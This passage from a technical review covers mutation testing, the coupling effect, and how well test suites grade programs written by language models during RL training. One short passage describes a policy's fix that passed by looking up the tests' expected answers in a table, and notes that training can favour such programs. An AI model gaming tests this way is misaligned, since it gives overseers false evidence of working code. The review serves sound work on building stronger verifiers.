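The single test kills both first-order mutants, so it scores 100% on these two rules. But it also accepts a program that ignores both rules, which undercharges every non-member on an island and overcharges every member on the mainland. Two separate tests, one for each kind of customer, would reject that program.

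Wah, whose papers Gopinath and colleagues review, modelled how often this should happen. He treated a program as a chain of q functions, each of which takes one of n values and returns one of n values. A fault replaces a function with another chosen uniformly at random. A faulty program then passes one test with probability about 1/n and two tests with probability about 1/n². If p correct functions follow the last faulty one, the chance of passing one test rises to (p + 1)/n. With 1,000 possible values and nine correct functions after the fault, that is 1%. The effect weakens as the chain gets longer, and Wah considered it unreliable once q approaches n. He also warned against trimming a suite until only one test detects each fault.

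Gopinath and colleagues argue that the model is too simple. Real functions often return a different type of value from the one they take, and some faults are more likely than others. A programmer may write a quicksort with a small bug but is unlikely to write a random shuffle by mistake.

Their own derivation considers one test and two faults. Split the program into a function g followed by a function h:

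1. The test detects a fault in g, so the faulty g passes a wrong value to h.
2. A second fault changes h. The two faults cancel if the faulty h turns the wrong value into the output that the correct program would have given.
3. If h has m possible inputs and n possible outputs, there are n^m functions that could take its place.
4. Fixing the output for one input leaves n^(m − 1) of them, so the share that hides the first fault is n^(m − 1) / n^m = 1/n.

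The test therefore still detects the first fault with probability 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of possible outputs. If a fee can take 1,000 values, the chance of masking is one in a thousand. If a function returns only yes or no, the chance is one half, so masking is a concern for short tasks with yes/no answers.

Unlike Wah's model, this one does not predict more masking in longer programs. In a loop, for instance, the share of hidden faults after a second pass is

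(1/n)(1/n) + ((n − 1)/n)(1/n) = 1/n,

the same as after the first.

The derivation still treats replacement functions as equally likely, which may understate how often masking occurs. In the parcel example, the island charge and the discount cancel because both are 3, and round or repeated amounts are common in real requirements. Gopinath and colleagues expect masking to be rare among realistic faults too, because a slightly faulty h will usually treat the wrong value much as the correct h did, and the test already detects that result. But they could not assign probabilities to the possible cases, so they turned to data.

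The theory also excludes faults that can't be divided between two functions. A function that swaps two values contains the line x, y = y, x. Changing both names on the right gives x, y = x, y, which does nothing. No split into g and h puts one of these changes in each part, so the theory doesn't guarantee that tests that catch each change separately will catch both together.

### How often masking occurs in real code

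Gopinath and colleagues measured masking in 25 Java libraries from the Apache Commons collection. For each past change to a library, they applied the reverse change to the latest version and ran the latest tests. They kept the reversals that compiled and made at least one test fail. Then they combined random pairs, up to 100 per library, and checked whether the tests that failed on either reversal alone still failed on the pair.

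The final sample had 1,126 pairs of faults. A test that detected one of the two faults also detected the pair in an estimated 99.9% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 99.8% to 100%. For every pair, at least one of the tests that had detected its individual faults also detected the pair.

For the largest library, commons-math, they also combined up to 64 reversals at a time. The last column in this table is the third column divided by the second.

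| Reversals joined | Tests that failed on the separate reversals (average) | Of these, tests that passed on the combination (average) | Share masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.67 | 0.03 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 14.67 | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 30.53 | 0.17 | 0.6% |
| 16 | 59.25 | 0.42 | 0.7% |
| 32 | 109.85 | 1.37 | 1.2% |
| 64 | 220.25 | 3.00 | 1.4% |

Masking stayed rare, but its share more than tripled between 2 and 64 faults, although the theory predicts a constant rate.

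The 99.9% is also an average from a regression on the number of failing tests, so pairs that fail many tests influence it most. Masking matters most for faults that only one or two tests detect, and the researchers saw more of it there. In the library commons-beanutils, which had only five usable reversals, joining two of them reduced the average number of failing tests from 4.8 to 1.6.

The design favours coupling in two more ways. Two changes chosen at random from a library's history probably affect unrelated code and so have little chance to interact, whereas a policy that misunderstands a task makes several mistakes in the same function. The researchers also kept only faults that the tests already caught, so the result can't show how many real faults a suite would miss.

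### How close real bugs are to correct code

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, in *Mutations*, distinguish two versions of the competent programmer hypothesis, the idea that programmers write code that is close to correct. The strong version, that the first draft of a whole program is nearly correct, is plainly false for large programs. Mutation testing needs only the weak version, that each individual fault is a small departure from correct code.

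To measure the size of real faults, they collected the histories of more than 5,000 GitHub projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell. They labelled 4,800 changes by hand as bug fixes or other changes, and trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier was right about 79% of the time, so the bug-fix samples include some other changes. After removing comments and formatting, they compared successive versions token by token, where a token is the smallest meaningful unit of code, such as a name, number or operator.

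A typical fault involved three to four tokens, while a standard mutation operator usually changes one. *The Theory of Composite Faults* cites the same data to claim that 90% of faults involve fewer than ten tokens. These sizes seem to refer to each separate piece of changed code, and one bug fix can contain several. About 48% of the Python fixes and 24% of the C fixes changed only a single line.

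Few real changes matched a mutation operator. Even among single-line changes in Python, 61% matched none of the standard ones. Changes to constants made up 21%, which gives some support to mutants like m4, the wrong boundary in the fee function. Changes to a binary operator, which mutation tools commonly introduce, made up less than 0.2%. An earlier study of 296 errors in the typesetting program TeX found that 21% were single-token faults.

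So real faults are close to correct code, but most are further away than a mutant, and the number of possible programs grows quickly with distance. Suppose a function has 30 tokens, each with 10 plausible replacements. Then 300 programs differ from it in exactly one token, and about 4 million (4,060 · 10³) differ in exactly three. Gopinath, Görz and Groce (2022), in *Mutation Analysis*, restate the first premise as the finite neighbourhood hypothesis, which says only that a fault lies within a limited number of edits of the correct program. This version fits the data better, but it relies on the coupling effect to explain why tests that catch one-edit faults would also catch faults several edits away.

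Token counts can be a poor measure of how far a buggy program is from the correct one. *foundations of mutation analysis* (2014) notes that a missing statement counts as a complex fault under the usual definition, though the programmer may have forgotten only one line. Ahmed (2021) instead searches for a chain of mutation operators that turns the fixed program's syntax tree back into the buggy one, and counts the operators. By this measure, a forgotten line is one step away if the tool can delete statements.

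Textual distance is also a weak indicator of how differently two programs behave. Shin and Bae define the distance between two programs as the number of tests on which they differ. The mutants m2 and m4 each differ from the reference solution by one token. With one test for each weight from 1 to 100 kilograms, m4 is at distance 1 from the reference and m2, which reverses the comparison, is at distance 99. According to *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults*, studies that try to make artificial faults realistic have nevertheless relied mainly on textual measures.

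### When the author is a language model

The coupling effect should hold whoever made the mistake, because it concerns programs and tests. The competent programmer hypothesis is about authors, and the evidence for it comes from changes that people made to their own projects. For a reward test suite, it remains unclear how far the policy's wrong programs are from the reference solution.

In the original argument, P only has to be close to some correct program. A tester who mutates the reference solution needs the policy's program to be close to that particular one. Consider a policy that computes the fee by adding 2 for every kilogram above 10, but starts counting one kilogram too late:

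```
def fee(w):
    cost = 5
    for k in range(11, w):
        cost = cost + 2
    return cost
```

Changing one token, 11 to 10, makes this program correct. Its text is very different from the reference solution, which has no loop, but it behaves identically to mutant m6, which subtracts 11 instead of 10. Any test that kills m6 therefore rejects it too. The argument can still hold for a program with an unfamiliar approach if its mistake has the same effect as a mutant's.

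Missed requirements are harder to classify, and a model may well miss some if it skims a long task statement. Omissions are common in human code too. *Mutations* cites a study of nine C projects in which 64% of faults were missing pieces of code, although in its own larger sample changed code was more common than added or removed code.

If the reference solution handles a requirement in one statement, a single mutation that deletes the statement exactly reproduces the fault of omitting that requirement. Wang and colleagues found that language models rarely delete code when generating mutants, so they may not produce this one. If the requirement needs code in several functions, reproducing the omission takes several mutations, and the tester has to rely on coupling. Two omissions can also cancel each other out, as with the island charge and the member discount.

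A solution can meet some requirements without any code for them. For example, a task may require a function to leave the caller's list unchanged, and the reference solution may comply by never writing to it. Deleting or altering the solution's statements is unlikely to produce a mutant that breaks this rule, because breaking it takes extra code. The test suite could score 100% without checking that the list is unchanged.

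Other programs are many edits away from the gold patch, such as the fix in Rajan's audit that looked up the tests' answers in a table. Because that fix gives the right answers on exactly the inputs that the suite tries, tests that kill small faults are not especially likely to reject it. Training may make such programs more common, because it rewards any program that passes the tests.

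## Whether a high mutation score predicts detection of real faults

Theory can't show whether tests that kill mutants also catch the mistakes that programmers really make, so researchers have compared the two on collections of past bugs. Their results conflict, partly because testers use mutation testing for three purposes that need different evidence:

- Writing tests for surviving mutants, in the hope that a test for a particular mutant will also catch a particular fault.
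- Ranking suites, on the assumption that the one with the higher score catches more faults.
- Estimating a probability, as if a suite with a score of 80% would catch about 80% of faults.

The evidence is fairly good for writing tests, mixed for ranking suites and poor for estimating a probability.

### Bugs and the mutants that resemble them

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) studied several programs with known faults and large pools of tests. They concluded that mutants made by operators are similar to real faults, and that faults planted by hand seem to be harder to detect than real ones. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) notes that the real faults came from a single C program of about 5,000 lines. That program had 38 faults, and suites that killed more mutants tended to find more of them. Namin and Kakarla (2011) used the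 same program and faults but found only a weak correlation between mutants killed and faults found.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used a much larger set of bugs. They searched the histories of five Java programs and found 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. They kept the 357 bugs that a test reproduced and whose fixes they could separate from unrelated changes. These bugs became the first version of Defects4J, a widely used benchmark.

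For each real bug, one experiment compared pairs of test suites that differ in one test. The weaker suite passes on the buggy program, and the stronger one has an added or improved test that exposes the bug. The experiment then counted how many mutants of the fixed program each suite killed. If mutants are a good substitute for real bugs, the stronger suite should kill more.

| Effect of the exposing test on line coverage | Pairs | Pairs in which the stronger suite killed more mutants |
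|---|---|---|
| Executes new lines | 222 | 209 (94%) |
| Executes no new lines | 258 | 153 (59%) |
| All pairs | 480 | 362 (75%) |

The mutation score therefore reflected 153 improvements that line coverage did not. But a test that executed no new lines killed only two more mutants on average, which barely changes the score of a program with hundreds of mutants.

For 262 of the 357 bugs (73%), a test that exposed the bug also killed at least one mutant that the weaker suite had missed. For the other 95, Just and colleagues checked by hand which mutation operator could have produced such a mutant.

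| Operator needed | Bugs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger version of an existing one | 25 | A forgotten return statement; arguments in the wrong order; a search for the first dot in a name instead of the last |
| A new one | 7 | A forgotten call that makes text safe to show on a web page; a division that drops the fraction |
| No obvious one | 63 | A fix that changed the algorithm |

Most tools do not delete return statements, probably because the resulting Java program often fails to compile. A language model is not limited to a fixed list of operators, so it could write many of the mistakes that require a stronger or new operator. The 63 bugs without an obvious operator are a more serious limit, since they make up 18% of the total.

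These pairs show that a test which catches a bug usually kills new mutants. A tester looking for unknown bugs needs the reverse, that a test which kills a mutant will catch a bug. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring this with probabilistic coupling, the share of tests killing a given mutant that also catch a given bug.

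Suppose a policy writes a fee function that charges 5 for an 11-kilogram parcel, and the pool has one test for each weight from 1 to 100 kilograms. Only the test at 11 catches the mistake. Mutant m4, which moves the boundary to 11, also fails only that test, so its coupling with the policy's mistake is 1. Mutant m5, which replaces w − 10 with w + 10, fails all 90 tests above 10 kilograms. Only one of these catches the mistake, so the coupling is 1/90. Any test that kills m4 therefore catches the mistake, but a tester who kills m5 will probably do so with a test that misses it.

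Across 231 bugs from Defects4J, Chen and colleagues found that a bug's highest coupling with any mutant was close to the probability that a suite chosen to kill every mutant would catch the bug. Papadakis and colleagues found that half of their bugs had at least one mutant with an Ochiai similarity of 0.9 or more, which means that nearly the same tests fail on the mutant and the bug. But such mutants made up less than 1% of the total. Killing all the surviving mutants would include these, whereas the mutation score mostly reflects the rest.

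Google's bug history also supports writing tests for surviving mutants. Researchers there analysed past fixes of high-priority faults and found evidence that mutants were coupled to those faults. If the company's mutation system had checked the changes that introduced the faults, it would have reported surviving mutants, and tests written to kill them could have prevented the bugs. In practice, prevention would have depended on developers noticing the comments and writing suitable tests.

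### How suite size can create a correlation

Larger suites kill more mutants and catch more bugs because they contain more tests. This can make the mutation score look like a better predictor of bug detection than it is. In the invented example below, a tester draws 400 suites from a pool of tests for a program with one known bug. Half of the suites have 10 tests and half have 100.

| Suite size | Suites with a score below 70% that catch the bug | Suites with a score of 70% or more that catch the bug |
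|---|---|---|
| 10 tests | 32 of 160 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| 100 tests | 32 of 40 (80%) | 128 of 160 (80%) |
| All suites | 64 of 200 (32%) | 136 of 200 (68%) |

Overall, suites with high mutation scores catch the bug about twice as often as suites with low scores, and the correlation between a high score and catching the bug is 0.36. Among suites of the same size, the correlation is 0. Size is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the score and whether the suite catches the bug.

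Papadakis and colleagues tested for this with 231 Java bugs from Defects4J and 68 bugs from four C programs. They pooled the developers' tests with tool-generated tests, about 1.4 million of them for the Java programs. For each bug, they drew 10,000 suites of random size, up to 20% of the pool, and another 10,000 at each of 20 fixed sizes, from 2.5% to 50% of the pool.

Papadakis and colleagues found that when test suite size varied, most correlations between the mutation score and detecting the real fault were between 0.35 and 0.75. When size was fixed, they fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20. The results were similar in C and Java. The researchers concluded that size explains a major part of the association.

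They also ranked suites of the same size by mutation score and compared the top 10% with all suites of that size. The top suites were significantly better at catching 138 of the 231 Java bugs and 59 of the 68 C bugs, even though the correlation between mutation score and bug detection across all suites was weak. For these bugs, the average improvement was 11% for Java and 46% for C.

Mutation score can correlate weakly with fault detection overall even if suites with very high scores catch more faults, because detection may not rise steadily with score. For example, if suites scoring anywhere from 50% to 90% catch a bug 30% of the time, and those above 95% catch it 70% of the time, the overall correlation will be weak when few suites score above 95%. Papadakis and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Chekam and others of 61 real bugs in four C projects, which took suite size into account and found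 that detection rose significantly only once suites reached relatively high scores.

The parcel suite is an extreme case, because it scores 80% without catching the wrong boundary at 11 kilograms. It gains the test that catches this fault only when the last mutant is killed.

### The objection to holding size fixed

Chen and colleagues, who include Just, reject the method behind the weak correlations, which compares only suites of equal size. They argue that developers write tests to cover behaviour or kill mutants, rather than to reach a set number, and the suite grows as a result. If size results from the effort to raise the score, holding it constant removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. The correlations alone cannot show whether size is a result of that effort or a separate cause of fault detection. The number of tests is also an arbitrary unit, because a developer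 can put one check in each test or combine dozens in one.

The other objection is mathematical. A suite either catches a particular bug or misses it, and a correlation between a yes/no result and a score on a continuous scale can't reach 1. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the largest possible value is

maximum r = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)),

where p is the share of suites that catch the bug and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The maximum is 0.80 when half of the suites catch the bug, 0.58 when 90% do and about 0.27 when 99% do.

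Fixing the size often pushes p close to 0 or 1. If K of the N tests in a pool catch the bug, the chance that a random suite of n tests includes at least one of them is

p = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n tests from N. A bug called Closure-100 has 23 such tests in a pool of 6,068. A suite with 10% of the pool includes at least one of them with probability 0.91, so the correlation can't exceed 0.56. The observed correlation was 0.31, which is low on the usual scale but more than half of the possible maximum.

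The table shows the observed correlations for four bugs. Each size is a share of the test pool.

| Bug | Tests in the pool that catch it | Random size, 0–20% | Fixed size, 5% | Fixed size, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang-51 | 1 (0.01%) | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Closure-100 | 23 (0.38%) | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Math-6 | 152 (2.0%) | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Chart-24 | 1,998 (42%) | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

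Nearly every suite of a fixed size catches Chart-24 and Math-6, which leaves almost no variation in detection for the mutation score to predict. For Lang-51, which only one test catches, holding suite size constant makes the correlation between mutation score and detection stronger. If suite size fully explained that correlation, holding it constant should weaken the correlation for every bug.

This is a convincing reason not to treat a correlation of 0.05 to 0.20 as proof that the mutation score hardly matters. It doesn't prove that the score matters a lot, since a low maximum keeps the correlation small whether the underlying relation is weak or strong. The figures for test suites of random size also include any effect of size.

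### Choosing tests by the mutants they kill

Chen and colleagues tested whether choosing tests by the mutants they kill catches more bugs than choosing the same number at random, a more practical question than correlation. For each of the 231 Java bugs, they started with an empty suite, drew the developers' tests at random, and kept a test only if it killed a mutant that the suite had not yet killed. They built suites for code coverage the same way, keeping a test only if it covered new code. They repeated each procedure 100 times per bug and compared the results with random suites of the same size.

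Selecting tests by coverage and selecting them by mutants both worked better than random selection. Until the suites covered all the code that the available tests could reach, coverage worked as well as mutants or better. After that point, coverage could no longer guide the selection, and switching to mutants gave the best results. Suites built to kill every mutant were substantially larger than suites built for coverage alone, so the extra detection requires extra tests.

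Mutants were clearly better than coverage for shortening a suite. Chen and colleagues took suites that caught the bug and removed tests from them. Many suites no longer caught the bug when cut down to the tests needed for full coverage, but most still caught it when cut down to the tests needed to kill the mutants.

For a reward test suite, these results support writing tests that execute all of the reference solution's code before writing tests for the surviving mutants. Google's code-review system follows a similar order, since it makes mutants only on lines that tests already cover. However, the experiment selected from tests that developers had already written, at least one of which was known to catch the bug. A tester who has to invent the missing test may do worse.

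### Suites that language models write

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, repeated the comparison with tests written by 11 language models. Some models ran both with and without extended reasoning, giving 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote tests for 318 Java methods from Defects4J, once from the fixed version and once from the buggy one. This produced 8,268 suites with 101,123 tests. They generated the mutants with PIT, a rule-based tool.

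The results below are for test suites that the models wrote from the fixed code. A suite counts as catching a bug if at least one of its tests passes on the fixed version and fails on the buggy one.

| Comparison | Correlation of mutation score with bugs caught |
|---|---|
| Random groups of 100 methods, all models pooled | 0.48 |
| Random groups of 100 methods, one model at a time | Below 0.4 for every model |
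| The 13 settings, one average for each | 0.86 |
| The 13 settings, 3 tests per method | 0.70 |
| The 13 settings, 5 tests per method | 0.70 |
| The 13 settings, 10 tests per method | 0.83 |

The score ranked the models well, even with the number of tests fixed. With only 13 data points, one unusual model could change these figures considerably.

Each model wrote one suite per method from the fixed code, so the random groups differed mainly in which methods they contained. The low correlations for single models therefore suggest that when one set of tasks has a higher score than another, that is poor evidence that its tests catch more bugs. They can't show whether the score identifies the better of two suites for the same task, which is what a tester repairing a reward test suite needs to know.

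Branch coverage, the share of a program's decision outcomes that the tests exercise, ranked the 13 settings as well as the mutation score did, with a correlation of 0.86. Much of the mutation score's success may also come from coverage. When Zhao and colleagues counted only mutants in code the tests execute, the score's correlation with bugs caught was just 0.49 and not statistically significant. Branch coverage takes less compute and may therefore be enough for ranking models.

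Suite size had almost no correlation with the mutation score in this study (0.03 when the researchers pooled all the models). They suggest this is because a model writes more tests when a method has more behaviour to check, whereas earlier researchers drew larger and larger samples from one pool of tests. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), larger suites tended to have lower mutation scores, with a correlation of −0.31 for the number of tests and −0.39 for lines of test code. That study compares the score with other measures of the suites, not with real bugs.

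Size can distort a comparison of reward test suites, and how much depends on how the suites were built. If one suite has 100 random inputs and another has the first 10 of them, size will explain much of the difference in their scores. Size is less of a concern when a model writes a few tests for each task.

Researchers can avoid the problem by changing something other than the number of tests. The main experiments in *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) keep the mutants and suite size the same and vary only how the tests determine the expected result. Another comparison uses suites of 4 and 81 tests for the same module, so the paper also reports kills per test and limits its conclusion to those two suites.

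Zhao and colleagues could not calculate a useful mutation score for tests written from buggy code, because mutation testing starts from tests that pass on the original program. A test that exposes the bug fails on that program and would have to be discarded. One buggy method in their study compares two pieces of text but wrongly returns false when Java stores them as different types. A model wrote a test requiring false when given this code, and a test requiring true when given the fixed code. A wrong reference solution would cause the same problem in a reward test suite, since checking tests against it would mean keeping the bad test and rejecting the good one.

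### Why the score is not a probability

None of these studies supports reading a mutation score of 80% as an 80% chance of catching a fault. Papadakis and colleagues used a suite's mutation score, its size, and both together to predict whether it would catch a bug. Using both gave the best predictions, but most were only moderately accurate.

The mutation score also depends on the choice of mutants. The comparison by Wang and colleagues showed that the same tests can score much higher on one generator's mutants than on another's. The tests' chance of catching a real bug is the same in both cases, so at most one of these scores can equal it. Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the tests will catch every real bug, because some bugs resemble no mutant.

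To find the probability that a suite will catch a wrong program, a tester needs a sample of the wrong programs the suite will have to reject. The natural source is the policy itself. The share of the sample that the suite catches estimates the probability for similar programs, with the usual sampling error.

The bugs in these studies differ from a policy's mistakes. Human developers made them in established projects, and every bug in Defects4J has a test that exposes it, so the benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody found. The projects' own tests had also missed many of the included bugs at the time, whereas a policy's failed attempts include crude errors that almost any test would reject. A suite could therefore catch a larger or smaller share of a policy's mistakes than of the bugs in Defects4J.

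The studies also don't establish whether a suite's score on model-written mutants predicts how well it detects real faults. Wang and colleagues showed that such mutants can closely resemble real bugs, but did not compare mutation scores with detection rates. Zhao and colleagues did, and found a correlation of 0.86, but they used rule-based mutants and bugs made by people. That correlation therefore cannot be assumed to hold for a suite that is scored on model-written mutants and then used to grade model-written code.

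## Wrong solutions by people and models used as mutants

A tester can learn how often a suite will catch a policy's mistakes by running it on wrong programs that people or models have already written. Each of these programs is a natural mutant, a failed attempt to solve the task. The tester also checks that the suite accepts correct solutions. Most of this work uses programming contests, because websites such as Codeforces have already judged millions of submissions.

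### The share of correct programs accepted and of wrong programs refused

Researchers who build tests for contest problems treat a suite as a classifier and report two rates:

true positive rate = correct programs accepted / all correct programs

true negative rate = wrong programs refused / all wrong programs

False rejections lower the true positive rate, and false passes lower the true negative rate. The true negative rate is a mutation score that uses wrong solutions by people and models as the mutants. If the labels are right, there are no equivalent mutants to remove, because every wrong program violates at least one of the task's requirements.

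The table shows both rates for seven invented submissions to the parcel task. The original two tests are fee(3) = 5 and fee(20) = 25, and the last two columns each add one test to them.

| Submission | Label | Original tests | With fee(11) = 7 | With fee(0) = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the reference formula | Correct | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| B: a loop that adds 2 per extra kilogram | Correct | Accept | Accept | Accept |
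| C: the formula, with an error for a weight of 0 | Correct | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| D: flat fee up to 11 kilograms | Wrong | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| E: a loop that starts one kilogram late | Wrong | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| F: 5 + 2w above 10 kilograms | Wrong | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| G: always 5 | Wrong | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| True positive rate | | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
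| True negative rate | | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

When m7 was in the set, both extra tests raised the mutation score by the same amount. Here, fee(11) = 7 raises one rate, but fee(0) = 5 lowers the other.

A suite that rejects every submission has a true negative rate of 100%, so neither that rate nor the true positive rate means much alone. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found many suites close to this in CodeContests, a large collection of contest problems used for training. They ran the tests for 10,166 problems on 1.72 million submissions, up to 100 correct and 100 wrong ones per problem. On more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the wrong submissions and at least 90% of the correct ones.

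CodeContests made most of its tests by randomly altering existing inputs, and only 67.1% of the generated inputs met the limits in the problem statements. Some problems also have several right answers, but the tests accepted only the stored one. For example, a task may ask for any order in which each job comes after the jobs it depends on.

### Choosing a few tests from many

Researchers were already using natural mutants to shorten test suites in 2023. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, extended HumanEval from an average of 9.6 tests per task to 764. They had ChatGPT write test inputs and then altered those inputs automatically, leaving the reference solution unchanged. The new tests lowered the measured pass rates of 26 models by up to 28.9%. The old tests had accepted one program that was supposed to return the sorted common elements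 of two lists but converted them to a set after sorting, which loses the order.

Running 764 tests per program is slow, so Liu and colleagues also built a short version with about 16. They looked for a small subset that still did everything the full suite did, by one of three measures:

- Branch coverage: the subset executes every branch that the full suite executes.
- Mutants killed: it kills every artificial mutant that the full suite kills.
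- Model samples killed: it refuses every wrong program by a language model that the full suite refuses.

The third measure used only programs from models other than the one under evaluation, because a new model's mistakes are not known in advance.

In the parcel task, the three measures can lead to different choices of tests. Suppose the full suite has tests at 3, 11, 12 and 20 kilograms, and the models have written two wrong programs. One always charges 5, and the other forgets the flat fee and charges 5 + 2(w − 10) for every weight. Branch coverage needs one light and one heavy parcel, so the tests at 3 and 20 are enough, but they miss a wrong boundary. The test at 11 alone kills mutants m2 to m6 but accepts the program without the flat fee, which is right at 11 kilograms. Rejecting both wrong programs takes the test at 3 and any heavy parcel, not necessarily the one at 11. A subset that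 satisfies all three measures has to contain the tests at 3 and 11. Liu and colleagues combined the measures in the same way for their short version, which they report to be about as effective as the full suite.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Themis*, found that coverage and similar criteria did not work for shortening the test suites of contest problems. They relied on wrong programs instead, and prompted models of different sizes to imitate programmers of different skill, because a weak programmer's slow method and an expert's fast one fail on different inputs. They kept the tests that exposed these programs, along with the longest inputs, to catch slow programs, and the shortest, to catch boundary mistakes.

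This cut the suites to about a fifth of their size, roughly 20 tests per problem. With the strongest generator, DeepSeek-R1, the share of wrong programs detected fell only from 95.6% to 94.7%. The original tests from TACO, the source of the problems, detected 89.3%. Ye and colleagues made the wrong programs for this measurement by the same method as the ones that guided test selection, so these results apply to mistakes of that kind. The figures also don't cover how often the tests reject correct programs.

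### Building stronger tests for training

He, Choi and colleagues (2025) observe in *HARDTESTGEN* that random inputs often fail to expose a badly chosen algorithm. Suppose a task gives a tree with n nodes and asks for the sum of the distances from every node to the root. A naive program walks each path separately and takes about n · d steps, where d is the depth of the tree. The depth of a random tree grows only like log n, so the program finishes in time. On a tree that is one long chain, d is about n, and with n = 100,000 the program needs billions of steps.

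To find such inputs, they prompted a model to describe flawed solutions to each problem, then think of situations where those would fail, then write programs that generate matching inputs. They ran up to eight human solutions to get the expected outputs and kept the tests if two solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs.

He and colleagues measure recall, which is the true positive rate, and precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct. Precision depends on how many correct programs there are to begin with. If c is the share of correct programs among all attempts,

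precision = TPR · c / (TPR · c + (1 − TNR)(1 − c)),

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. Take a suite that accepts 95% of correct programs and refuses 90% of wrong ones. If half of the attempts are correct, precision is 90%. If the policy solves the task only 5% of the time, precision is 33%, and two of every three rewards go to wrong programs. The true negative rate is the better measure for comparing suites, but precision shows what the policy learns from.

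The researchers compared their tests with those of TACO and CodeContests on programs written by three models and by people. They labeled the programs using official tests or the verdicts of the contest websites. Each table cell gives average precision, then recall.

| Programs written by | TACO | CodeContests | Tests by He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61%, 79% | 52%, 86% | 79%, 92% |
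| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 70%, 79% | 62%, 90% | 82%, 95% |
| GPT-4o | 88%, 75% | 85%, 89% | 93%, 96% |
| People | 81%, 81% | 78%, 86% | 79%, 93% |

The inputs aimed at flawed solutions raised precision on the weakest model's programs from 65% to 79%, with almost the same recall. On the hardest problems, the CodeContests tests had a precision of 11% for that model, so about nine in ten of the programs that passed were wrong.

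Wang and colleagues replaced the tests for the CodeContests problems. A model wrote one program that generates inputs and another, called a validator, that checks them against the limits in the problem statement. Another program, a checker, accepts any right answer when a problem has several. Both rates are at least 90% on almost twice as many problems with the new tests as with the old ones, and they kept those problems for training.

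That filter is less strict for problems with few submissions, and the minimum was ten of each kind. A suite that rejects 80% of wrong programs on average has a 38% chance of rejecting at least nine out of ten, but less than a 1% chance of rejecting at least 90 out of 100.

Adding tests can't raise the true positive rate, because a program must pass every test, so a new test can only reject more programs. According to *CodeContests-O* (2026), larger versions of the suites by Wang and colleagues raised the true negative rate to 89.35% but lowered the true positive rate. Removing or repairing bad tests can improve both rates. The refinement process in *CodeContests-O* raised the true positive rate from 86.04% to 89.37% and the true negative rate from 89.42% to 90.89%.

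A high average detection rate can also hide how many tasks have tests that miss some wrong solutions. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) introduces SAGA, which uses human solutions to guide the choice of tests. With 50 tests per problem, SAGA detected 93.81% of wrong solutions, compared with 82.85% for 100 random tests. But it caught every known wrong solution on only 41.33% of problems, compared with 21.89% for the random tests. A 93.8% detection rate would give about this result if each problem had 14 wrong solutions and the tests missed each one independently, since 0.938¹⁴ is about 41%.

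### Searching for an input that breaks one program

The methods so far write tests for a problem and then count how many wrong programs the tests catch. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from wrong programs, about 6,000 submissions that Codeforces rejected but the *CodeContests+* tests accept, and has a model search for an input that exposes each one. A search succeeds if the input meets the problem's constraints, the reference solution handles it, and the submission fails on it.

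The model reads the code and can run it on small inputs to check for suspected bugs. It then writes a program that generates the full-size input. A separate component targets programs that compare texts by a hash, a number computed from each text. These programs treat two different texts as equal if their hashes match. If the hash has M possible values, about 1.18√M random texts give an even chance that two of them have the same hash. For a 32-bit hash, that is around 75,000 texts, which a computer can generate quickly. A few dozen ordinary tests would almost never include two different texts with the same hash. This component applied to only 0.4% of submissions, but it broke every one of those.

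Breaking the programs was hard even though all of them were known to be wrong. The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, broke 65% of them when it reasoned first and 24% when it did not. GPT-5-mini broke 51%. Newer models would probably do better.

Shi and colleagues had the model attack the validators and checkers before it attacked any submissions. In one problem, a number may lie between 0 and 29, but the validator required at least 1, so no test could cover 0. In another, the statement limits the number of friendships to 100,000, but the validator allowed almost 2 million, enough to make a correct program run out of time.

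On problems with a single right answer, the inputs the search found raised the true negative rate from 85.72% to 96.31%. Part of this rise comes from the procedure, because the model wrote the inputs to break wrong submissions from the same dataset. The rate is probably lower on wrong programs that the search did not target.

### Whether the stronger tests improved the trained models

All four groups that built tests for training also trained models on them and measured the models on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. Compared with training on older tests, Wang and colleagues' tests raised scores by 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on difficulty, and Ye and colleagues' tests raised them by 0.6 to 1.4 points across four models. He and colleagues' model gained 2.5 points on a subset of 105 problems, where training on the older TACO tests had left it scoring lower than before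 training. The percentages that Shi and colleagues report correspond to 134 of 287 problems solved, instead of 126.

All the gains are in the same direction, but each is small. In the SWE-Gym experiment, average results differed by a similar amount, yet the results of repeated runs overlapped. Ye and colleagues show the effect of weak tests more clearly. When they trained on a collection of synthetic tasks with easy tests, almost every program soon received the full reward, which left the policy little to learn from.

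### Labels that come from old tests

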